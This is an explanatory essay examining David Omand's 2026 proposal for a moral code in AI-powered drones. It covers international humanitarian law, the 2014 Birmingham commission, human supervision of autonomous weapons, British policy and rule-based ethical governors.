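# David Omand's call for a moral code in AI-powered drones

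## What David Omand proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. For more than ten years, diplomats, lawyers, engineers and campaigners have argued about whether anyone should build more capable ones and use them against targets that include people. Part of that argument concerns a moral code for the weapon, meaning built-in rules, numerical weights or trained dispositions meant to keep it within ethical and legal limits, so that it holds fire where a conscientious soldier would.

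In June 2026 Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, called for work on a moral code for AI-powered drones. He argued that the speed of modern war had made such a code necessary and that AI was now good enough to make it possible. A commission he chaired in 2014 had considered much the same question and answered no.

Omand ran GCHQ in 1996 and 1997 and sat for seven years on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers. He was the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator, according to BATTLESPACE Updates' *Making the Case for Drones* (2014). He is now a visiting professor at King's College London. He made his case for a moral code in AI-powered drones at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026, in discussion with the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright. He then adapted his remarks into an essay, *Drone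 warfare with a moral code*, for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas.

He also gave an interview to the Guardian, which Glenton (2026) quotes at some length in *Former spy-chief-turned-arms-firm-adviser says military AI can be moral...*. Omand described his call as one "to really get some work done on this", so that future AI-powered weapons do not arrive without a moral component. He is asking for research and design, and his essay contains no draft of a moral code and no plan for a particular weapon.

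Glenton, who writes for the British website The Canary and is openly hostile to Omand, also reports that Omand advises Paladin Capital Group, an investment firm with major interests in AI and cybersecurity. Citing the pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade, Glenton adds that Omand has worked with the arms companies Leonardo and Babcock. Such ties are a reason to check Omand's premises carefully, but they are not evidence that any of them is false.

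### Weapons, laws and loops

The word "autonomous" covers more weapons than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a broad definition includes anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radar), some anti-armour weapons, automatic close-range defences and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Phalanx, a gun system that protects ships, is a standard example. It identifies and attacks incoming missiles, aircraft and surface vessels according to criteria that its operator has set. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson, who describe the system in *Killer Robots* (2014), a policy memo for the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, note that it could not do its job if a person had to authorise each engagement.

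International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to both sides, regardless of who started the war or why. Three of its rules govern the choice of targets, and nearly every argument about Omand's proposal depends on one of them.

Distinction is the rule that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In the wording Wood quotes, combatants must "not make civilians the object of attack", and they must not carry out indiscriminate attacks. For example, a gunner may fire on an army supply truck but not on a baker driving past it, no matter how much the baker's death would demoralise the town. This makes distinction a constraint, meaning a limit that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

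Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", the legal wording cited in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). Destroying an occupied block of flats to stop one mortar would very probably break this rule, while bombing an army headquarters with a civilian cleaner inside might not. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", and whether harm counts as excessive depends on what the attacker expected at the time.

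Precautions in attack require forces to do everything feasible beforehand to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. A commander who can wait an hour for a market to empty without military disadvantage must do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats disproportionate attacks and precautions under separate headings. The separation matters for machines because even if a weapon recognised every tank perfectly, its attack on one parked beside a full school could still be unlawful.

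In addition to the law, forces follow rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. These are often stricter than IHL, which permits some expected civilian deaths. The British Ministry of Defence told a UN inquiry that its aircraft should not release weapons unless there was "zero expectation of civilian casualties", a policy that the campaign group Drone Wars UK quoted in its review of the 2014 commission's report. Omand wants a weapon's moral code to work like rules of engagement, with humans controlling it and adapting it to the setting.

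The last two terms describe the person's role. A human in the loop approves each attack, as the crew of a British Reaper drone does when it decides to release a missile. A human on the loop, whom Omand calls "a supervisor rather than a participant", sets limits in advance, monitors the system, and can intervene while it acts. A sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic and watches the screen is on the loop.

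### What the commission said in 2014

The University of Birmingham set up the commission and published its report, *The Security Impact of Drones*, on 22 October 2014. The academic lead was Nicholas Wheeler, a professor of international relations. The Birmingham Policy Commission's members included a vice president of the arms company Finmeccanica UK and a staff attorney at the human rights charity Reprieve, along with academics and retired officers.

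Most of the report concerned drones that a pilot flies from the ground, and the commission favoured them. The University of Surrey's *Feeling better about 'drones' shouldn't make us feel easy about war* (2014) quotes the report's central conclusion that such aircraft "do not fundamentally alter the ethical or legal challenges" facing British governments. Drone Wars UK called the report "unashamedly 'pro-drone'". But the commissioners' approval depended on the pilot, and they opposed drones that would operate without one.

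The commissioners had reasons beyond the three targeting rules. *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014), a summary by the Washington think tank CNAS, records their fear that autonomous weapons would encounter unanticipated situations and act in unintended ways. They also thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to hold anyone accountable for war crimes committed without human control. They invoked the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply where no specific rule does. They set out the opposing case, including the idea that machines might one day obey IHL better than people do, but were not convinced by it.

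In the essay, Omand writes that, given "the state of machine learning in 2014", nobody could have programmed lethal autonomous weapons to fight on the ground in line with the Geneva Conventions. The obstacles he names are telling civilians from combatants and exercising proportionality. He therefore limits the finding to the technology of 2014 and to ground combat.

The limit to ground operations is well supported. CNAS also reports that the commission's doubts centred on ground operations, and that the commission saw large opportunities for such weapons in gaining control of the air. Omand's wording on proportionality is identical to a phrase from the report quoted in UNA-UK's *Birmingham Policy Commission calls for international action on drones and killer robots*, so on this point he appears to be copying the text rather than remembering it.

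The limit to 2014 is less well supported. In the summary published by the University of Birmingham, the commission says it "will not be possible" to build autonomous weapons capable of distinguishing combatants from civilians as the law requires. That sentence gives no date, does not mention machine learning, and is not restricted to the ground. CNAS gives the finding only a vague time limit, "for the foreseeable future". In the University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay, but the government must do more*, written the day after the launch, Omand and Wheeler described programming a computer to separate military targets from civilians as "a step well beyond presently conceivable technology", which leaves room for a later change of mind. A few lines further on, they wrote without qualification, "This is not something that can be programmed."

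So the finding was less tied to the technology of its time than Omand now suggests. The commissioners were probably judging the technology they could foresee, though they and their chair sometimes stated the judgement as if it were permanent. It was reasonable for Omand to revise a forecast when the technology changed, but his revision covers only part of what the commission said. Better software might fix a failure to recognise civilians, but it doesn't address the objection based on the Martens Clause. The worry about accountability also needs a separate answer, which Omand tried to supply in 2026.

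The commission's request to the British government also has a milder and a stronger version. In the passage CNAS quotes, the commission wanted the UK to take a leading role in talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, and to help secure "a new and widely endorsed international normative framework". In its launch press release, carried by BATTLESPACE Updates, the commission went further and urged the UK to build a consensus around "an effective ban". Omand and Wheeler asked for regulation "or even pre-emptive prohibition". The commission already knew that some countries might ignore any such restraint.

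Two weeks after the launch, Omand joined two members of parliament and a retired admiral in signing a more specific appeal, Watson, West and Caton (2014), *Open letter to Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond*. The signatories asked states to require "individual attacks to remain under meaningful human control". They also wanted legal reviews before anyone developed weapons with significantly more automation, and public explanations of how states were keeping control of the weapons they had.

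None of this required the government to reverse its policy. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015) recalls that the Ministry of Defence had already said in a 2011 doctrine note that it "currently has no intention to develop systems that operate without ...". In a parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, ministers called the commission's report "a useful contribution" to discussion of armed drones.

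Müller and Simpson, who cite the commission's report, looked at the same technology in 2014 and reached the opposite view. They thought it "wholly plausible" that some autonomous weapons would soon follow distinction and proportionality better than humans. Their example was a weapon that hunts tanks, since tanks have no civilian use and give off a recognisable heat signature. They accepted three military reasons for letting a machine decide to kill: combat too fast for human thought, weapons too numerous for human operators, and communication links that might fail. Omand's 2026 essay gives much the same reasons, citing hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and jammed communications. Much of his present argument about speed was therefore in print within weeks of his commission's report, but he thinks the AI has changed since then.

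### The argument in six premises

Omand builds on a picture of how people decide. A sound decision, he writes in the essay, joins two kinds of thinking: an analytic kind that examines evidence and options, and an emotional kind that draws on memories, hopes and fears and lets people apply their values. Battlefields already show, he says, that AI can do the analytic part of a decision to use lethal force. He then asks whether it can do the rest. He does not number the steps of his answer, but six premises carry it:

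1. Modern combat moves too fast for a human to approve every individual attack.
2. The moral questions in an attack are weighted trade-offs that the laws of war already contain.
3. Engineers can now train AI to apply those trade-offs.
4. An AI trained in this way would make fewer errors than people make under pressure.
5. The commander who set the weights is accountable for what the weapon does, and its logs make that accountability traceable.
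6. Russia and China already field weapons with no human in the loop, and a treaty banning them is unrealistic.

The premises about speed and rival states are meant to show that autonomous weapons are coming whether or not anyone wants them. If only those premises were true, they would support building the weapons but not giving them a moral code. The premises about trade-offs and training are meant to show that a code is feasible, and those about errors and accountability are meant to make the result acceptable. A critic who wants humans to keep approving each strike has to dispute the claim about speed. A critic who thinks the code is unachievable will dispute the claims about what AI can weigh and learn.

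Omand insists that speed, rather than anyone's choice, removes the human from the decision. Radar may detect a hypersonic missile only seconds before impact, and a swarm can act faster than a person can follow. He calls this "a constraint of the operational environment" rather than a failure of policy. His examples are a British or French warship under drone attack, perhaps in the Strait of Hormuz, and Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, and he briefly mentions Ukraine. The ship and Iron Dome are both defending against incoming weapons, which is morally much easier than choosing whom to attack in a town.

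The second premise is where the moral content lies. Omand lists what a human operator in the loop has to assess before a strike. In slightly shortened form, the questions are:

- Is this a legitimate military target?
- How confident am I in the intelligence that identifies it?
- What is the likely military effect of attacking?
- How many civilian casualties should I expect?
- Is that harm proportionate to the military advantage?
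- Could I achieve the objective another way, at lower civilian cost?
- Can I afford to wait, or must I act now?

The list is a decent summary of the law. It begins with distinction, goes on to the ingredients of proportionality, and ends with precautions, which also cover the duty to check the intelligence. Omand says no new ethics is needed, and to that extent he is right. (One principle he mentions elsewhere, acting only with a reasonable prospect of success, comes from the philosophical tradition on when to go to war. It is not a targeting rule in the Geneva Conventions.)

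He then describes the questions as "weighted trade-offs between competing values", but this doesn't fit all of them. Weights are numbers that set how much each consideration, such as civilian harm, counts in a decision. Balancing confidence against time pressure may well be a trade-off of that kind, but deciding whether a target is legitimate is not. A weapon that treated legitimacy as one weighted consideration among others would attack civilians whenever the military gain was large enough, which the principle of distinction forbids. Omand mentions applying "moral constraints" at one point, so he may intend some limits to be absolute, though he doesn't say which.

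This premise is also somewhat at odds with Omand's earlier account of decision-making. He first describes ethical judgement as coming from the emotional brain and says that calculation cannot replace it. Later he says the operator's questions are "not mystical intuitions" and treats them as variables a machine can work through. Both may be true if the emotional judgement comes earlier, when a commander decides how much a civilian life should count, which seems to be what he has in mind.

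His third premise explains his change of mind, and he words it cautiously. He writes that it "should be possible" to train an AI to act ethically, and that a trained system "ought to be able to" find the best course under the weights its commanders have assigned. As support, he cites generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) and AI that can write complex code, but no trial in which a weapon applied the laws of war. He also treats training a system and assigning it weights as one operation, though a disposition that an AI has learned from examples need not exist as a number that a commander could set. He acknowledges that a tethered mine in a declared minefield raises fewer ethical questions than an autonomous system in a crowded city. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, rejects the premise. In remarks that Glenton quotes, Cole says that AI "merely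 processes data" and cannot judge who is a civilian or whether a loss of life is proportionate.

Omand concedes that AI systems will never be perfect and that difficult cases will always exist, but he expects these systems to make fewer mistakes than a person with three seconds to decide under fire. In the Guardian interview that Glenton quotes, he went further, saying that the result could be a system "ethically superior to human decision making" and that relying on humans in such moments would probably lead to far worse collateral damage. Omand presents better-than-human compliance as a prediction, whereas Müller and Simpson made it a condition that a weapon must meet before anyone may distribute it.

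Omand holds "the commander who set the weights" responsible for a wrongful strike, and he regards this as one of the strongest points in favour of his approach. Investigators find it extremely hard to reconstruct what a soldier was thinking in combat, whereas a machine that logs its weights and inputs leaves a record that others can audit, challenge and improve. Omand's own commission raised the accountability problem in 2014, and his answer is more specific than the commission thought likely. Müller and Simpson would instead treat such a weapon like a licensed medicine, so that if a user follows the guidelines and something still goes wrong, the body that approved the weapon is responsible.

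In his sixth premise, Omand states that Russia and China have fielded autonomous weapons that decide to use lethal force with no human in the loop, though he names no specific weapons. He also appeals to fairness, asking whether European countries can in good conscience send their forces to fight such opponents without similar weapons. He sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning these weapons. In 2014 the commissioners also expected some states to ignore restraint, but they took this as a reason for Britain to push harder for international rules.

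Omand therefore concludes that a human should take responsibility for the system and its parameters, and that the machine has to make the decision when there is no time for a person to be in the loop. He calls this "in many ways" a shocking prospect but sees no alternative. He does not suggest that the machine could be a moral agent "in any philosophically robust sense", meaning a being that understands right and wrong and can answer for its conduct. People do the moral reasoning and encode it in advance, and the machine works with the variables and weights they chose. Elsewhere in the essay he writes more loosely of systems that can "reason morally in the ways that we want", but he says he wants to be precise about the narrower claim.

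In a letter he signed in November 2014, Omand asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In 2026 he instead wants lethal decisions to remain under "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision".

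## Human supervision when there is no time to decide

Omand would give up individual human decisions because there may be too little time to make them. If a missile will hit a ship before anyone on board can judge what it is, requiring someone to approve each shot in effect forbids shooting. Few people would insist on approval in that case. It is harder to say how many attacks leave so little time, and what a person can still usefully do during them.

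### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person can have three roles in the use of a weapon that finds its own targets. The person can approve each attack before the weapon carries it out, or veto attacks, in which case the weapon goes ahead unless told in time to stop. The person can also set limits beforehand on where, for how long and against what the weapon may act, and then take no further part. Omand's phrase "on the loop" covers both vetoing and setting limits.

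Vetoing a shot takes about as long as approving one. To stop a wrong shot for a good reason, a supervisor has to notice that the weapon has picked a target, identify the target, conclude that it is the wrong one, and act before the shot is irrevocable. Someone approving the shot does much the same work. But if time runs out, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject to a veto shoots. So if Omand is right that seconds are too few for approving an attack, they will usually be too few for vetoing it as well. A supervisor would still be present, but the only real human contribution left would be the limits someone set earlier.

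Suppose twenty drones close on a ship and the crew has thirty seconds. A supervisor who looked at every drone would have a second and a half for each, which is too little time to compare its radar track with other information. The supervisor could still shut down the whole system on realising that it had just fired at a friendly helicopter. That option is worth having, but it comes after the first mistake, and switching off a ship's defences during an attack may be fatal.

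A human veto works better when events are slow. A loitering munition may circle for many minutes before it dives, and an operator with a working video link can call it off. Designers could also let a weapon fire on obvious threats and refer doubtful ones to a person, who would then have fewer decisions to make. This works only if the weapon's software can reliably identify uncertain cases.

Omand also lists jammed communications among the pressures pushing humans out of the decision, but jamming is a separate problem from speed. Once the link is lost, the supervisor can't veto a strike, even if the drone has another hour to fly. An accident in May 2026 may have been an example. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian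 electronic interference. Western officials told the newspaper of a theory in the Latvian military that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. If so, better limits might not have helped either, because a ban on attacking targets in Latvia doesn't work if the drone can't detect that it is there.

### Which attacks are really short of time

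Omand's example of a warship under attack from a drone swarm supports his argument well, though it is less clear-cut than it looks. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometres in about half a minute, while a propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than a quarter of an hour. A swarm of slow drones is hard to stop because there are so many of them and because the ship's radar may detect them late.

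People still make some of the decisions in a hypothetical example of such an attack from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, in a 2026 briefing on the country's targeting plans. Several drones approach a military base on an island. A Royal Navy ship shoots some of them down, and the rest get past. People at a headquarters then confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to destroy the remaining drones. Nothing in this response needs to be automatic except perhaps the ship's own last-ditch defence.

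The speed argument succeeds for that last-ditch defence. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, one speaker suggested that a system used only for a ship's self-defence in an obvious battle could have "almost full autonomy", because following the law there is relatively straightforward. The speaker thought the question of human control was still open for more general uses. Even on the ship, the captain's decision to switch the system to automatic need not be rushed, because it can be made hours before an attack, with a chart of the shipping lanes and a list of scheduled flights to hand.

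Missile defence is an even stronger example for Omand. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. Nobody is inside a rocket, so a mistaken interception generally wastes little more than an expensive missile. But this success supports Omand's case less than he wants, because shooting down rockets does not require a machine that can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Countries have adopted automatic air defences without needing such a machine. POST notes in a briefing on military automation that these defences, which react faster than their operators can, have been in service for over twenty years, and one report it cites estimates that 89 countries use them.

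Omand mentions a tethered sea mine in a declared minefield as an ethically easy case. It also involves no urgency, since a moored mine may wait for months. Nobody approves its attack or can veto it. A simple contact mine cannot tell a destroyer from a ferry, so nearly everything depends on the mine staying where the navy put it and the navy warning ships to keep away. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines made these limits law. It requires moored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and states to notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military circumstances permit. So people have long accepted some weapons that work without any supervision, because the limits on them were tight.

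The argument from speed is weakest in crowded cities. It does apply to some attacks there, since a drone protecting a platoon under fire from a rooftop might have to shoot back within seconds. But if an army sends a drone to hunt for enemy fighters and the drone waits, the army may lose the target or, at worst, the drone, which has nobody on board. Losing the target could matter a good deal, since a fighter who escapes may kill someone the next day. Still, the attacker has chosen the moment. The duty to take precautions often requires an attacker who can wait to do so, and hypersonic missiles don't change that.

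Ukraine uses drones that hunt people as well as equipment. The Financial Times describes one, the Saker Scout, which uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) links the growing ability of drones in Ukraine to choose their own targets to Russian jamming. Jamming may be a good military reason for autonomy, but Omand's warship example is so persuasive for a different reason, so these drones would need a separate defence.

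In planned attacks on fixed targets, the attacker's own methods create most of the time pressure. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses claims that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, a pace people could not have reached alone. Commanders have reasons to strike many places at once, such as surprise. But a building will usually still be there the next day, so someone has time to check what it is used for before it is attacked.

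One of the buildings hit in that war was a school. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Bloomberg report that some staff at the American command responsible relied too much on the AI in their targeting software, Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, a check that a slower process would have had time for.

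Software can also create the time pressure that Omand wants machines to relieve. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the whole team. Omand compares his logged and audited machine favourably with a human decision "made in three seconds under fire", but software could impose a similar pace on teams that are not under fire. If an army buys a system that works at that rate and its people are too slow to judge the decisions, the army has caused the shortage of time by buying the system.

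In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand writes that the retreat of humans from these decisions is "not a failure of policy". He is right about a missile seconds from impact, when a person has no time to decide, but for most other attacks, reducing the human role is a policy choice, whether good or bad. Defenders of that choice can reply that whoever decides faster wins. That is an argument about competing with rivals, and it needs evidence of what the extra speed gains.

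### What supervisors of air defences have achieved

Air defence crews have worked beside highly automated weapons for decades, so their record is the best available evidence on how well human supervision works. In two of the worst accidents, people had at least a minute to think.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's published account of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The account also says that if they had waited, the jet's flight path would soon have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

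Human approval failed in this case, but the limits on the system had already been set too loosely. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles drew on many types from around the world, when they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the system's operation as largely automatic. According to the report, there were nine engagements with ballistic missiles in about thirty days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, but Patriot's operators had prepared for mostly hostile skies. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed an American navy pilot.

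Giving people the final decision therefore did not ensure that they made one. Someone sympathetic to Omand could fairly ask why armies should keep pretending that people decide, and whether they should improve the machine instead. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the Tornado, but the improvements needed are ordinary ones, such as narrower criteria, a better way to recognise friendly aircraft, and orders that match what is actually in the sky. A more sophisticated moral code would not have helped the pilots, because the system had mistaken their plane for a missile, and no code would require it to spare a missile.

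The other accident took place in the Strait of Hormuz, where Omand sets his imagined battle. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Frightened members of the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system and believed that a fighter was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation found that the data showed the aircraft climbing, as airliners do after take-off.

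This supports Omand's view of human judgement under pressure, but it fits much less well with the idea that combat at sea is morally simple. Aegis had the aircraft's height but did not identify it as an airliner, and an automatic system with badly chosen criteria could have fired too. A captain in a busy strait has to consider airliners before switching the defences to automatic.

### Control, authority and command

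There are now three similar, competing phrases for the control people should keep over weapons. "Meaningful human control" is the oldest and most demanding. According to the campaign group Article 36, it requires that the user has accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, that there is timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and that someone is accountable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN talks that June, still uses the phrase for what weapons must not remove from decisions about force.

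Whether a weapon meets this standard depends largely on what counts as one attack. The Phalanx gun can meet it if a captain who turns the gun on against a single incoming salvo has ordered one attack, but not if every shot is a separate attack. A drone sent to search a city for a week and kill any fighters it finds would fail on any sensible reading, since nobody could have judged the circumstances of each death.

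Omand's "meaningful human authority" requires only that a person take responsibility for the system and keep its settings suited to the context. He gives no test of when such authority stops being meaningful. He doesn't say how well commanders must understand the weapon, how large an area they may release it into, or how long their settings may stay in use before someone must review them. It would be hard to call a commander's authority meaningful if they set the weights in January and left the drone to patrol until June, though they would still have some authority.

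"Meaningful human command" falls between the two. The philosopher Kate Devitt argued for it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), borrowing from medicine, where patients can sign an advance directive that tells doctors what to do if they can no longer speak for themselves. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders work through the circumstances a weapon may meet and authorise particular actions before they deploy it. Like Omand, Devitt drops the demand for a decision in the moment, but replaces it with slow deliberation beforehand about a definite operation, with a record of what the commander agreed to. Omand would lose nothing by adopting it. Its weakness, as with advance directives in hospitals, is that a situation may arise that the directive doesn't cover.

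### What Britain requires

British governments have mostly avoided all three phrases. In a January 2022 answer published on Parallel Parliament as *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the defence minister Jeremy Quin promised "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". A person who helps to design, test or switch on a weapon is involved in its lifecycle, so the promise doesn't require anyone to be involved when the weapon fires.

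The ministry formalised the standard that June in a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may not include real-time supervision. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) quotes the paper's statement that real-time human supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". The bishop asked when supervision would count as such a constraint, and whether people would still supervise a weapon at the point of any decision to take a life. Another question in the Lords, published by Parallel Parliament, asked how the ministry would turn "context-appropriate" into guidance that officers could use. These questions were warranted because the phrase does not specify who has to do what.

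Ministers could also reassure people without ruling much out, because Britain defined autonomous weapons narrowly. Enemark explained in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to Parliament, that the definition required a machine able to understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. That describes a very sophisticated AI that might exist one day, whereas a broader definition would include some weapons already in service. In 2024 the government told the UN that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any, and that no state should. By "fully autonomous" it meant weapons operating without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The assurance is therefore partly circular, because a weapon that kills without anyone's approval is not "fully autonomous" in this sense so long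 as the ministry judges the human involvement appropriate.

The ministry's detailed rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024. They require project teams to assess ethical risks against five principles, including responsibility, understanding and reliability, and the main parts of the defence organisation to name a senior officer for responsible AI. These duties are useful because they make someone ask about human involvement before a project goes ahead, but they don't set a minimum time or amount of information that a person must have before a strike.

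Meanwhile, Britain has been working to speed up targeting. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a Digital Targeting Web, a set of systems linking sensors, weapons, and the people or software that make decisions. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. POST reports that the government wanted a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, and announced £1 billion for the work. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, and British policy as one of "meaningful human control", which is stricter than the ministry's own wording.

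The instructions to industry call for automation but also require human involvement. In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence tells companies to "assume automation" and to design for operations at machine speed, with rules written as software and audit records that nobody can alter. Its requirements for teaming people with AI include that humans must "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this takes the decisions away from the humans. The ministry probably meant that the AI should do the augmenting, since in the accompanying scenario human operators validate the AI's recommendations.

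In February 2026 the ministry began to review its own regulations. In its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), it said it wanted rules "as permissive and simple as possible" and asked companies where they had lost time or money because of regulation. The review mainly concerns safety and operating rules, and none of its six questions is about human control over the use of force.

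At the end of May, days before Omand spoke in Cheltenham, the Financial Times reported that some officials wanted human involvement in choosing and attacking targets to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the paper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. He mentioned existing British missiles that "fly forward and identify targets and strike them", and insisted that he was describing current policy.

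The two halves of Carns's remark contradict each other, but he had a fair case on policy, because the 2022 paper contained no promise of a human in the loop for every attack. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. If the officials get their way, the change will be larger than anything Carns described. Under "context-appropriate", someone must at least argue that little or no involvement is appropriate in a given case, while "optional" would remove that requirement.

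Over the summer, the defence secretary John Healey resigned, Wes Streeting took over after a brief spell by Dan Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's spending plans, published that summer, point towards more autonomy. *The Defence Investment Plan* allots £1.8 billion to the targeting web over four years and £220 million to armed autonomous drones that will fly with Apache helicopters. It also funds work on AI-enabled swarms. In the plan, the ministry promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and the responsible use of AI, so the rules of 2022 and 2024 may not last.

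Burnham's government has continued to develop military AI. Cole and Wilkinson describe an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a September partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. They want mandatory testing and more openness alongside both. In a brief answer on 20 October, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), Uma Kumaran said for the Foreign Office that Britain promotes the "safe, legal and ethical" development and use of military AI, and listed its work at the UN and in NATO. The question was about international cooperation, and Kumaran did not say whether a person must approve a strike or be able to stop one.

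### Legal review of new weapons

Britain must review the legality of new weapons whatever its policy on human involvement. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state in the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Military lawyers carry out these reviews for the Ministry of Defence. They look at what the weapon does and how the forces intend to use it, and they can attach conditions. For example, they might approve a drone for use against ships in open water but not for use in a town.

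The duty has gaps. The treaty prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer asked or how the manufacturer answered. Each state judges its own weapons. A review also takes place before a weapon is used, so it cannot establish whether a particular attack will be proportionate.

Software makes weapons harder to review. A reviewer can test a shell and expect the next thousand to behave the same way, but an update can change overnight how a drone recognises targets. If the change is large enough to alter the weapon's effects, it makes sense to review it again. That could make it harder for the Ministry of Defence's new drone taskforce to field equipment "in weeks not years", as the ministry wants. Omand also wants commanders to adapt the moral weights to each context. Lawyers could not repeat a full review every time a commander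 changed a weight, so they would have to approve a range of settings in advance and have the engineers lock the rest.

The best time for the Ministry of Defence to give companies detailed legal requirements is before anyone builds the weapon. It could specify which targets the drone must never attack, when it must hold fire, how an operator can stop it, and what it must record. At present a supplier may get something much vaguer. The ministry's requirements for human-machine teaming cover the law in one line, which asks that AI support operate "within the legal framework established for targeting". A software engineer can do very little with that. If lawyers first see the product when it is finished, they may have to either reject years of work or approve it with conditions that soldiers must remember under fire.

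Some requirements are hard to specify early. A lawyer can write "do not fire outside this area" in a form that an engineer can test, but there is no agreed way to turn "do not cause excessive civilian harm" into a specification, even though it is just as binding. Engineers might try a fixed rule, a numerical weight or a disposition learned from examples, and a reviewer would need a different kind of test for each.

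## Three ways to build a moral code into a weapon

To make a drone spare civilians, an engineer can write rules that block certain attacks, write a formula that scores each possible action, or train a model on examples of good and bad decisions. Omand's phrase "moral code" could mean any of these. A commander can read and change a rule before a mission, but can't do the same with a tendency that a model learned in training. Much of what Omand promises therefore depends on which design the engineer chooses.

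### Rules that block a strike

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the best-known rule-based code in the late 2000s, with US Army funding. According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, it generally gets the credit as the first working example of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that decides to shoot and the hardware that fires, and it checks every lethal command on the way through:

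1. The drone's control software proposes a strike. Its sensors have labelled the target, for example as a combatant, and attached a figure for how certain the label is. If the figure is below a threshold that planners set before the mission, the drone may not fire.
2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
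3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the rules of engagement for that mission. A single match blocks the strike.
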